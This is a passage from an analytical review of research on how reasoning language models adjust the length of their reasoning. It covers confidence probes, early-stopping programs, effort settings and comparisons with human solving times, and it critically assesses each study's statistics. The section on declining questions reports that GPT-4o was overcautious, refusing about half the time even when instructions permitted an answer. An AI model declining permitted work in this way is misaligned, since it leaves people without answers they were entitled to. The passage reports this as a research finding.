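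Comparing matched problems would give a clearer answer. An experimenter could take problems that the model solves in nearly all of 50 attempts, with solutions of similar length, and compare those that people find easy with those they find hard. Longer reasoning on the harder ones would support the conclusion of Lugoloobi and colleagues. The experimenter could also take problems that are equally hard for people but that the model solves at different rates. If reasoning grew longer as the success rate fell, its length would be tracking how hard the problems are for the model. This second comparison should use only successful attempts, since failed ones may run long for other reasons.

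*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) calculated correlations between features of a model's reasoning and its accuracy separately within each level of human difficulty. For Claude 3.7, these correlations were not significant across a whole set of science questions, but they were significant among the hard graduate-level ones. Pooling problems of different difficulty can therefore hide a relationship as well as create one.

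### Signals during the reasoning

A model could also update its estimate once it starts reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations as it reasoned about 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four tokens, a probe predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.84. Predictors based on length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

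Much of that 0.84 comes from mixing easy and hard problems. The model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, so a probe that could only tell the two groups apart would reach about 0.77. Within the groups, the AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so the activations also contain information about success within each group. Because four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, most of the information probably comes from the question. By 32 tokens, the AUROC had risen to 0.84 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones, which suggests that the first steps of the attempt added some information.

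David also capped the output at 512 tokens, far less than reasoning models usually write on hard mathematics. To be marked correct, the model had to finish its answer within that limit, so the probe may have been predicting length as well as correctness. He didn't steer the signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, tracked a difficulty signal throughout the reasoning. They define the difficulty at each step as the number of tokens left before the reasoning ends, rescaled so that very long texts don't dominate. A probe fitted on 600 problems predicted this quantity closely from the model's activations. However, this definition counts an easy sum as difficult if the model needlessly repeats itself. The probe shows that the activations indicate how soon the model will stop, but not that the model is judging how well the work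 is going. The activations might indicate when the model will stop simply because it has started to write its conclusion.

When the predicted remaining length is short, a program by Tu and colleagues lowers the scores of words that introduce further reflection. On 500 MATH problems, this reduced the average output of the 7-billion-weight version of R1 from 3,955 tokens to 3,216, while accuracy stayed at 92.0%. As with an early-exit threshold, an outside program makes the comparison and changes what the model does. Saving tokens without losing accuracy suggests that the model wasn't making full use of the information itself.

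*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports a link between the difficulty of programming problems and the directness of the activations' path, but this link depends heavily on the correction for length. Directness is the distance between the path's first and last points divided by the total distance travelled, so longer reasoning automatically lowers it. For example, a path of *N* random steps typically ends about √*N* steps from its start, so its directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

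Correcting for length changed the median correlation in reasoning models from −0.73 to 0.41. On mathematics problems, the corrected figure was only 0.05. On logic puzzles it was 0.26, but models without reasoning training had almost the same figure, 0.24. Two similar correction formulas gave closely matching results, but two other methods of removing the effect of length gave different results. The finding that harder programming problems produce more direct paths is therefore less secure than the figure of 0.41 suggests.

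The researchers also removed from the recorded activations all the information about difficulty that a linear probe could read. The relationship between difficulty and directness hardly changed, and they conclude that the two are separate. This is a weak test, since on the programming problems it removed only three directions from activations with 3,584 dimensions, which would barely alter the shape of any path. It also changed only the recordings, not the running model, so it can't show what determines reasoning length.

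### Measures of effort other than token count

All of the length results treat every token as equal effort. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose counting only the tokens whose predictions settle in the model's late layers. They convert each layer's activations into next-token probabilities and compare these with the final layer's. A token counts as a "deep-thinking token" if the two stay clearly different until about the last 15% of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. Words such as "and" usually settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late.

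They measure effort as the share of such tokens in a response. They tested this measure on eight combinations of model and effort setting and four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. For each combination, they sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated the share with each group's accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687 for this share and −0.594 for the number of tokens. A measure of the model's confidence came close to the new measure, at 0.605.

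A correlation over five groups can be large even when the measure is a poor guide to any single response. The correlations also varied widely, and for one Qwen model on AIME 2024 the correlation was −0.657. The calculation mixed questions of different difficulty, so the correlation for token count may be negative simply because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

The measure did slightly better when used to compare attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses to each AIME 2025 problem with gpt-oss-120b, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens in their first 50 tokens, and took the most common answer. This gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the most common answer among all 48 responses, and saved about half the tokens. The saving is more impressive than the accuracy gain, which amounts to less than one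 of the 30 problems.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* measures the fraction of a response's steps that belong to failed lines of reasoning. Responses with a smaller fraction were more often correct in every model tested. Shorter responses also tended to be correct more often, but that pattern was less consistent.

Both measures may be good indicators of successful reasoning, but matching accuracy closely doesn't make them better measures of effort. The extra seconds people spent in the labour-in-vain experiments were still effort. A measure that counted only productive work would miss the cases that matter most for regulation, in which a system keeps working without getting closer to an answer. Token count includes that unproductive work, although it can't show how much of the computation at each token contributed to the answer.

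## Stated confidence and the effort models then spend

A researcher can also ask a model directly how likely it is to solve a problem, let it try, and compare its estimate with the result and with the length of its reasoning. If the estimate predicts the result but doesn't affect the length, the model has monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms.

### Confidence and reasoning length in nine models

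Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, made this comparison with nine models and 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before each problem, they used a separate prompt to ask the model whether it felt it knew the answer. The model had to reply with a score from 0 to 1 without calculating anything first. It then solved the problem and gave a second score for how certain it was of its answer.

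In most of the models, confidence stated before and after answering predicted correctness. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had an AUROC of 0.72 before answering and 0.76 after, where guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss reached 0.76 and 0.87. Gemma 4 was the weakest, with 0.53 before answering. Like people's confidence, the models' confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than at matching how often they were right. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.82 before answering, but a calibration error of 0.47. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all of Cao and colleagues' tests of ranking and calibration.

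To study reasoning length, Cao and colleagues sorted each model's problems by confidence and compared the lowest 30%, the middle 40% and the highest 30%. They divided the average length in each band by the model's overall average, so 1.2 means 20% longer than that model's average. The Claude models often wrote less on problems they were confident about, while several open-weight models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their confidence to decide how much to reason.

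The paper's title fits the open-weight models better than it fits Claude. Models that regulate their effort should write less when they are confident, but a learned mapping could also produce this pattern.

Dividing reasoning length by a model's average removes differences between models but not between kinds of problem. A model that is confident about coding problems and writes long reasoning for all of them would seem to write more when confident, even if it wrote the most on the coding problems it doubted most. Each outer band also has only 30 problems, so if lengths typically vary by half their average, a gap of up to about 25% between two bands could easily be chance. Cao and colleagues count how many of the nine models wrote more in the high band than in the low one, which treats a tiny gap the same as a large one.

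The first score may not measure the chance of success. One easy coding problem asked for a program that prints one of three words depending on which hand is raised. Sonnet gave it 0.30 beforehand and 0.99 after writing a few lines of code. Sonnet didn't recognise the problem, but any competent programmer could solve it. A model that regulated its effort well would not need to reason at length here, despite the low first score.

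The second score comes after the reasoning, so it can't have determined the length. The length could instead affect the score, as in Koriat's experiments, where people took long study as a sign of difficulty. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found little sign of such an effect in language models. Suppressing certain phrases made the reasoning considerably shorter, but average confidence stayed nearly the same across responses of different lengths.

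Comparing only high and low confidence could also miss sensible regulation of effort. A good reasoner works longest where more work helps most, which may be at moderate confidence. In their next experiment, however, Cao and colleagues found that extra attempts did help on their test questions when confidence was low.

### A program that decides when to retry

Cao and colleagues built a program that uses the two scores to control how many attempts Sonnet makes. Its decision rule is a support vector machine, a standard method that here draws a boundary between score pairs. They fitted it on the 100 problems, for which they knew whether each answer was right. The program accepts an answer if its scores fall on one side of the boundary and otherwise runs Sonnet again, up to four attempts in all.

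On a new attempt, the model sees the earlier answers, their confidence scores and a short reason for each score, and is told to try a different approach. It doesn't see the earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model reads their reasoning and picks one answer, without seeing any confidence scores.

The table shows results on 1,859 separate questions in science, programming and visual reasoning.

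| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Criticise and revise the first answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Add "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Always make four attempts and combine them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retry according to confidence | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The confidence-guided program was more accurate than making four attempts at every question, and it cost little more than half as much. These cost figures are rough, though. On the science questions, criticising and revising cost $0.41, less than the $0.50 for a single plain attempt, even though it averaged 1.7 attempts.

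Most of the gain came on questions where Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 42%. It rose from 36% to 55% at medium confidence and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, at high confidence. Extra work was therefore more worthwhile on low-confidence questions, at least when it meant making fresh attempts.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right questions to retry. On 100 of the test questions, the full program solved 47.0%, while a version that retried just as often but at random solved 45.7%. With so few questions, the full program's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Better evidence is that the first answers the program accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random.

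The scores therefore contain information about which answers to distrust that Sonnet doesn't fully use in a single attempt. But a program outside the model controls the effort, by comparing Sonnet's two numbers with a boundary that Cao and colleagues fitted using correct answers. As with early-exit networks, an engineer made the amount of computation depend on the model's confidence.

The gain also doesn't prove that Sonnet stopped reasoning too soon. Prolonging its reasoning with "Wait" helped much less than new attempts did. A model could be right to stop when continuing its current approach would help little, and still benefit from starting over.

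The second score also depends more on the question than on the attempt. Its standard deviation was 0.270 across questions, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at the same question. The program therefore hides the scores when the model picks a final answer. Because the score hardly changes between good and bad attempts, it is closer to an estimate of difficulty than to monitoring of the work.

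### Confidence and the decision to decline

Models can use their confidence to decide whether to decline a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers to each question. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, corrected by temperature scaling. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions but could also decline to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions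 it declined far better than the questions' difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are accessible. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted this direction on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of them when steered most strongly towards low confidence, 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence, and 28.2% without steering. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence shifting from the option to decline to the real answers.

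This figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, and used the change in that gap as their intermediate quantity. Since the model declines when that option has the highest probability, the gap is almost the same thing as the decision. The steering may have directly changed the model's preference for declining without changing its estimate of whether the answer was right. The evidence would be stronger if the same steering also changed the confidence the model states when it can't decline.

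The fourth phase avoids this problem by changing the rule instead of the confidence. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than *T* per cent confident, with *T* anywhere from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on this threshold and on its confidence from the first phase. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was

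$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where *C* is its confidence in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives about 46, so GPT-4o declined half the time even when the instructions allowed it to answer with far less confidence than it had. It was too cautious, but it did combine its confidence with a rule stated in words, much like the test with an unfamiliar price for tokens. Gemma rarely declined under the same prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

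They also asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Reasoning length could therefore depend on an internal signal of confidence even when it is unrelated to the confidence a model states, as it is in some of Cao and colleagues' models.

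*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models use their confidence strategically, judging from their behaviour rather than their self-reports. It found increasingly strong evidence of this in leading models released since early 2024.

Declining to answer is a single choice that the prompt offers explicitly, whereas a reasoning model can stop or continue at any of thousands of tokens. Kumaran and colleagues had the models answer without written reasoning. They call it an important open question whether confidence also controls explicit reasoning, including when a model checks a step, backtracks or abandons an approach.

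### Changing confidence during the reasoning

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's internal confidence affects how long it reasons. Once a model had proposed an answer in its reasoning, the researchers steered it along a confidence direction at every later token. Steering towards high confidence made responses 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, depending on the model, and slightly less accurate. Steering towards low confidence added an average of 2,511 tokens when the model had proposed its answer midway through the reasoning, and 370 when it was about to finish.

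This is the most direct evidence so far that something like confidence affects how long a model reasons. The slight loss of accuracy also fits, because a model with inflated confidence should stop too soon. In the earlier experiment on programming problems, a direction for problem difficulty changed reasoning length by at most about 5%. Length may depend more on how good the current answer seems than on how hard the question looked at the start.

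But a second direction, associated with committing to an answer, had a comparable effect. The confidence direction may work by making the model more ready to commit, whether or not it changes any estimate of being right. It would help to distinguish these explanations if steering also changed the model's answer to a separate question about how likely it is to succeed.

### Stopping the reasoning from outside

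Developers can also use a program to connect confidence to reasoning length. A common method, DEER, pauses the reasoning at words such as "Wait" and has the model give a trial answer. If the probability of that answer's tokens is high enough, for example 0.95, the program ends the reasoning.

In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) describe CoDE-Stop, a method that uses changes in a model's confidence throughout an attempt to decide when to stop reasoning. Correct attempts often reach a confident answer early, while wrong ones tend to run long with less reliable confidence. The researchers report that the method uses 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning and balances accuracy and computation better than earlier methods.

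A later audit, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks, applying every method to the same recorded reasoning. With full reasoning, gpt-oss-20b averaged 82.4% on mathematics and science. DEER lowered this to 77.3% and CoDE-Stop to 60.1%. One method based on statistical uncertainty kept the average at 82.4% but saved few tokens. No method was best in every case. The audit used one set of adapted implementations, so CoDE-Stop might do better with settings tuned for each model.

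Better stopping could in principle improve accuracy as well as save tokens. Nguyen and colleagues cut each attempt off at twelve different lengths and kept the shortest that led to a right answer. With lengths chosen in hindsight, gpt-oss-20b reached 89.4% accuracy. This figure is optimistic because a model with twelve chances to answer is more likely to get one right by luck. But further reasoning sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. When one stopping method got a right answer to a programming problem from an 8-billion-weight model derived from R1, methods that stopped later in the same reasoning got it wrong 17.9% of the time.

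A program can decide when to stop a model's reasoning without using a confidence score. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a separate model with 4 billion weights to read another model's reasoning and direct it to continue, be brief, skip ahead or conclude. Training rewarded correct answers and, among those, shorter ones. With this controller, the 7-billion-weight version of R1 wrote 53.3% less and gained 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on average over seven benchmarks. The same controller shortened the output of Qwen3-14B, which it had not been trained with, by 50.3% and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. The written reasoning evidently contains signs of when to stop, but here too a separate system acts on them.

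### Training on confidence alone

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, removed the outside program and trained reasoning models to predict their own confidence partway through a problem. They did not reward short reasoning or add a stopping rule afterwards.

The model first reasons normally about problems from past AIME competitions. At up to 32 points in each attempt, just before the word "Wait", the researchers obtain a trial answer of *n* tokens and compute its confidence as

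$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to token *i* of the answer. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the confidence is about 0.756. The researchers round this up to 76% and train the model to complete the sentence "my confidence in the answer so far is" with that number. Only the tokens of the number count towards the loss. The correct answer plays no part, so the model learns to predict its own probabilities, whether or not they are justified.

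Confidence is a reasonable guide to the value of further reasoning. Before the training, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano gained less accuracy from further reasoning when it was more confident. But it typically continued for another 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95. After the training, all four models reasoned more briefly. The table gives averages over two mathematics tests, one science test and two programming tests, with DEER for comparison.

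| Model | Accuracy before | After confidence training | Change in tokens | With DEER | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% | 48.7% | −49.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% | 53.1% | −21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% | 49.8% | −55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% | 69.9% | −2.5% |

The savings are modest, but accuracy barely falls on average. Some individual tests showed small losses, such as 2.9 points for gpt-oss-20b on one of the programming tests. DEER did worst on programs, cutting Nemotron's accuracy on one test from 89.7% to 47.1%. Its trial answers had at most 16 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which the first 20 tokens of a program contain only imports and function declarations, which a model can predict confidently without having solved the problem.

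### Does the trained model regulate its effort?

Some evidence suggests that models do regulate their own effort. The models had no training target for length, and no outside program stops them. When Hosseini and colleagues trained them with correct confidence labels, reasoning became 11.7% shorter for Gemma and 9.7% shorter for Nemotron. When the labels were shuffled among the training examples, Gemma's reasoning length hardly changed on the same test and Nemotron's grew by 4.0%. The reduction therefore seems to depend on the link between each point in the reasoning and its confidence. As training went on, Nemotron predicted its confidence better and wrote less.

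But the two changes could occur together without one causing the other. Confidence tends to rise as an attempt nears its end, so learning to predict it may strengthen a signal that the work is nearly finished. Hosseini and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by training models to predict how far through their reasoning they were. Gemma's reasoning became 7.3% shorter, more than half the effect of confidence training, but Nemotron's became 1.3% longer. Learning to predict progress could explain part of the effect in Gemma, but not in Nemotron.

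The content of the shortened reasoning gives another reason to doubt that the model stopped sooner because it was already confident. A model that did so should mostly drop the checking that follows a good answer. If checking took up 30% of the tokens and a 10% cut in total tokens came entirely from it, its share would fall to about 22%. Hosseini and colleagues labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, exploring or verifying, and found that the proportions changed relatively little. That looks more like a general shortening than a model stopping once it is confident, although some checking also happens before a model becomes confident.

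The training therefore makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the model regulates its effort by its own confidence estimate. A good next test would be to measure where the savings occur. If Nemotron still takes as long to reach 0.95 confidence but now continues for far fewer than 1,766 tokens afterwards, the training has probably tied stopping to confidence. If the reasoning before and after that point shrinks in proportion, the model may only have learned to write more briefly. An experimenter could also steer the model's confidence before and after training. If the training taught the model to use its estimate, the same change in confidence should affect reasoning length more after training than before.

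## Reasoning length compared with human thinking time

Reasoning length can also be compared with the time people need for the same problems, a measure that, unlike confidence, does not come from the model itself. The two match surprisingly well. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The journal PNAS published the study in November 2025 and, by the spring of 2026, had also published three critical letters about what such an agreement can prove, each with a reply.

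### Seven tasks

The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For R1, they counted tokens instead, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the work the model does on a problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. They also repeated the comparison with five other open-weight reasoning models.

Two of the seven tasks were arithmetic, with the sums written in digits or in words. The others were syllogisms, judgments of whether statements are logically consistent, relational problems (if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cas, who is tallest?), causal judgments about short everyday stories, and grid puzzles from the ARC collection. In these puzzles, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

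In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later reused every task except the grid puzzles. The table gives their figures, for which R1 attempted each problem once.

| Task | Problems | People tested | People's accuracy | R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 96.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 95.1% | 94.2% |
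| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Logical consistency | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relational problems | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Everyday causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

Studies that use these tasks measure agreement as

$$r = \mathrm{Corr}(\log C,\ \log T)$$

where *C* is the number of reasoning tokens for a problem and *T* is people's average time on it. Taking logarithms means that a doubling counts the same whether it is from one second to two or from ten to twenty.

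Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57. Squaring that gives about 0.32, so people's times account for roughly a third of the variation in R1's reasoning length among problems of the same kind. The correlation varied widely between tasks. It was 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational problems, which means the other five tasks averaged about 0.65.

The second headline figure, a correlation of 0.97, compares whole tasks. Each task contributes one point, its average time and average token count, so the correlation rests on seven points regardless of how many problems each task contains. If the seven were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1, which is still a strong relationship. But the researchers chose the tasks, which differ in many ways at once. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while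 grid puzzles took the most of both. A grid puzzle also involves more material to take in than a sum, so almost any measure of the amount of work would put those two in the same order.

The within-task figure is better evidence because the kind of problem, the instructions and the group of people tested stay the same. It can still reflect question length, because a longer question takes longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. The formula above doesn't correct for this. A later test on everyday explanations did, and a smaller correlation remained.

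### The exchange in PNAS

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the three letters and the replies. Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way.

De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They replied that the agreement is an empirical fact that needs explaining, and they place it at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. A rational account describes what a problem demands of any competent solver, while an algorithmic account describes the steps a particular solver takes. They had already told MIT News that they don't yet know whether the models represent information as the brain does. Their reply is sound, but in making it they give up any claim about effort regulation, since monitoring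 and control belong to the algorithmic level. A solver can take longer on harder problems without estimating how much work remains.

In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues argued that the comparison assumes a causal link that nobody had tested. They changed the effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that models wrote long reasoning for sums such as 2 + 2. They concluded that reasoning length may follow templates learned in training rather than what the task requires.

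The accuracy result is hard to interpret because these problems are so easy. R1 got every digit sum, syllogism and consistency problem right, so more reasoning couldn't have improved its accuracy. The result does suggest that much of the reasoning on these tasks was unnecessary. In the later test on everyday explanations, higher effort helped gpt-oss-20b on the hardest items.

The long reasoning on 2 + 2 is a different kind of objection, because it is compatible with a perfect correlation. Suppose a model's token count depends on human time like this:

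$$C = a\,T^{\,b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log C = \log a + b \log T$$

The correlation between the logarithms is then exactly 1 for any positive *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.01, the model writes 1,000 tokens on a problem that takes people one second and 1,047 on one that takes them a hundred seconds. It writes far more than the easy problem needs and hardly adjusts to the hard one, yet the correlation is still 1. A correlation therefore doesn't measure how much a model adjusts its effort or show whether the amount of effort is reasonable.

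De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length follows known sources of difficulty in arithmetic, and that models do their minimum amount of reasoning on trivial sums. Hu and Wang tested this reply with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one digit with two, presenting each comparison in both digits and words. People took longer on the harder version in all eight comparisons, though two differences could be due to chance. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

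The 48 comparisons amount to 16, each repeated at three effort settings that barely changed the lengths. Even so, 16 out of 16 at low effort rules out a template that gives every sum the same length. It doesn't rule out the possibility that some sums simply need longer solutions, since adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). The larger model also showed a reliable effect for digits, and the two models pooled showed no reliable effect for words. Hu and Wang see this as a match with a subtle human pattern, but they report no direct test of the difference between formats, and an effect can be reliable in only one format even if it is about the same size in both.

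Yueqing Hu, who also worked on both follow-up studies, wrote the third letter. Hu argued that reasoning text may be scaffolding that helps the model produce its next tokens without recording the computation that leads to the answer. This concern comes partly from the maze experiments of Palod and colleagues. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the text can predict human thinking times even if the text isn't a faithful record. Psychologists still use people's spoken accounts of their own thinking, although those aren't fully accurate either.

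The reply fits the account in *State over Tokens*, according to which the number of tokens can measure work regardless of what they seem to mean. The objection still applies when the tokens don't help at all, as with R1's needless checking on easy questions.

### Changing the effort setting

In their main experiment, Hu and Wang tested whether agreement with human times changes when a user asks for more or less reasoning. They ran the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on the same six tasks. Agreement should rise with effort if more reasoning brings out the real structure of a problem, but peak at medium effort if models think too little at low effort and too much at high effort.

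The correlations changed little with the effort setting. Within tasks, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one, but for any given task they stayed close together across the settings. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. These across-task figures come from six tasks and exclude the grid puzzles, so the long reasoning those puzzles require can't be the only reason for the original correlation of 0.97 between task averages.

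Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning among problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total. They compare this to an expert who has practised a procedure thousands of times and carries it out in much the same way with or without time to spare.

The evidence for this account is thin, because the effort setting hardly changed reasoning length. On arithmetic, the average length at high effort was about 1.0 times the length at low effort. The changes were larger on logic and relational problems, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. When a model writes nearly the same number of tokens at every setting, the correlation between its token counts and human times must also stay nearly the same. Hu and Wang acknowledge that unchanged agreement would be uninformative if the setting didn't affect length.

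Their statistical test was also inconclusive. It uses the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effort changes agreement})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effort makes no difference})}$$

A value below one third conventionally counts as moderate evidence of no difference, and a value above three as moderate evidence of a difference. The three comparisons gave 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. The data were a little over twice as probable if effort makes no difference as if it does, which is weak evidence of no difference. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of correlations, one for each combination of model and task.

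A model that regulated its own effort would have produced the same results. Someone told to take as long as they like over 7 + 5 still answers at once, because there is nothing more to work out. A model that stopped when it was confident would also write about the same amount on such sums at every effort setting. To distinguish this from an allocation fixed in training, the experiment needs problems where the effort setting matters, such as the competition mathematics that gpt-oss-20b solved far more often at high effort.

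*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* comes closer to that. On the everyday explanations, where higher effort did improve accuracy on hard items, gpt-oss-20b's correlation with human times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stable agreement therefore seems to be real, at least for this model, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. If high effort tripled the length of every response, *a* in the formula above would triple and the correlation wouldn't change, whether the model had estimated its chances on each problem or followed a learned mapping.

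### Models that copy another model's reasoning

Training makes more difference than the effort setting. DeepSeek published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. This training did not reward right answers. Hu and colleagues compared these models with R1 and with ordinary versions of the same models, which were trained to follow instructions but not to write R1's kind of reasoning. They asked the ordinary versions to think step by step and measured the length of the whole response.

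| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models | 0.53 |
| The same six models after imitating R1 | 0.34 |

The imitators' average length on each task was close to R1's, but they had not learned which problems R1 writes more about. After Hu and colleagues standardised the lengths within each task, the imitators' lengths across problems had a correlation of only 0.32 with R1's. The correlation was 0.39 for the ordinary models, which had never seen R1's reasoning. The difference between the two correlations could be chance (p = 0.09), but imitation didn't bring the pattern closer to R1's.

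Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to how the two kinds of training assign credit. Reinforcement learning keeps long reasoning that leads to right answers, whereas imitation gives decisive steps and filler tokens equal weight. They add that models trained by imitation make their reasoning about 2.44 times as long as before, regardless of the problem's complexity.

That multiplier can't explain the loss of agreement. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the imitators would still have scored 0.53. They must have lengthened their reasoning more on some problems than on others, in ways that don't match human times. The figure of 2.44 comes from average tokens per correct answer, which can rise by a steady factor from model to model even when the lengths for individual problems change by different factors.

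Some of the loss may also be noise. Hu and colleagues ran each model once per problem with random sampling switched off, a setting that makes reasoning models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. In the test on everyday explanations, averaging 25 ordinary runs raised gpt-oss-20b's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging might also recover part of the imitators' loss. The difference between R1 and the imitators is only just significant (p = 0.044), because the comparison has six models on one side and one on the other. The evidence for the drop from the ordinary models to the imitators is stronger (p = 0.011).

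The ordinary models in the table, which had no training on long reasoning, came much closer to R1 than the imitators did, and V3, the model R1 was built on, came closer still. Hu and colleagues describe the agreement with human thinking time as emerging from reinforcement learning, but their figures suggest that most of it exists without that training. Models learn from human writing that harder problems have longer solutions, and that alone may produce a correlation of about 0.5. Reinforcement learning appears to preserve this pattern and perhaps strengthen it, while imitation of long reasoning disturbs it.

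### Everyday explanations, moderation and invented words

All these results come from one set of tasks, most of which have a formal structure that a model could have learned to associate with reasoning length. For example, some forms of syllogism are hard, and a model could have learned to write more for those. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* used problems without such markers, in which the task is to find the best explanation for what one observes. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and afterwards "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't show how hard the choice is.

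The study timed 120 people on 160 such items, with 40 items each. The length of an item had a correlation of 0.67 with people's times, so reading accounted for a large part of them. After removing the effect of length from both times and token counts, the study found these correlations:

| Model | Correlation with human times, item length removed |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 |
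| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
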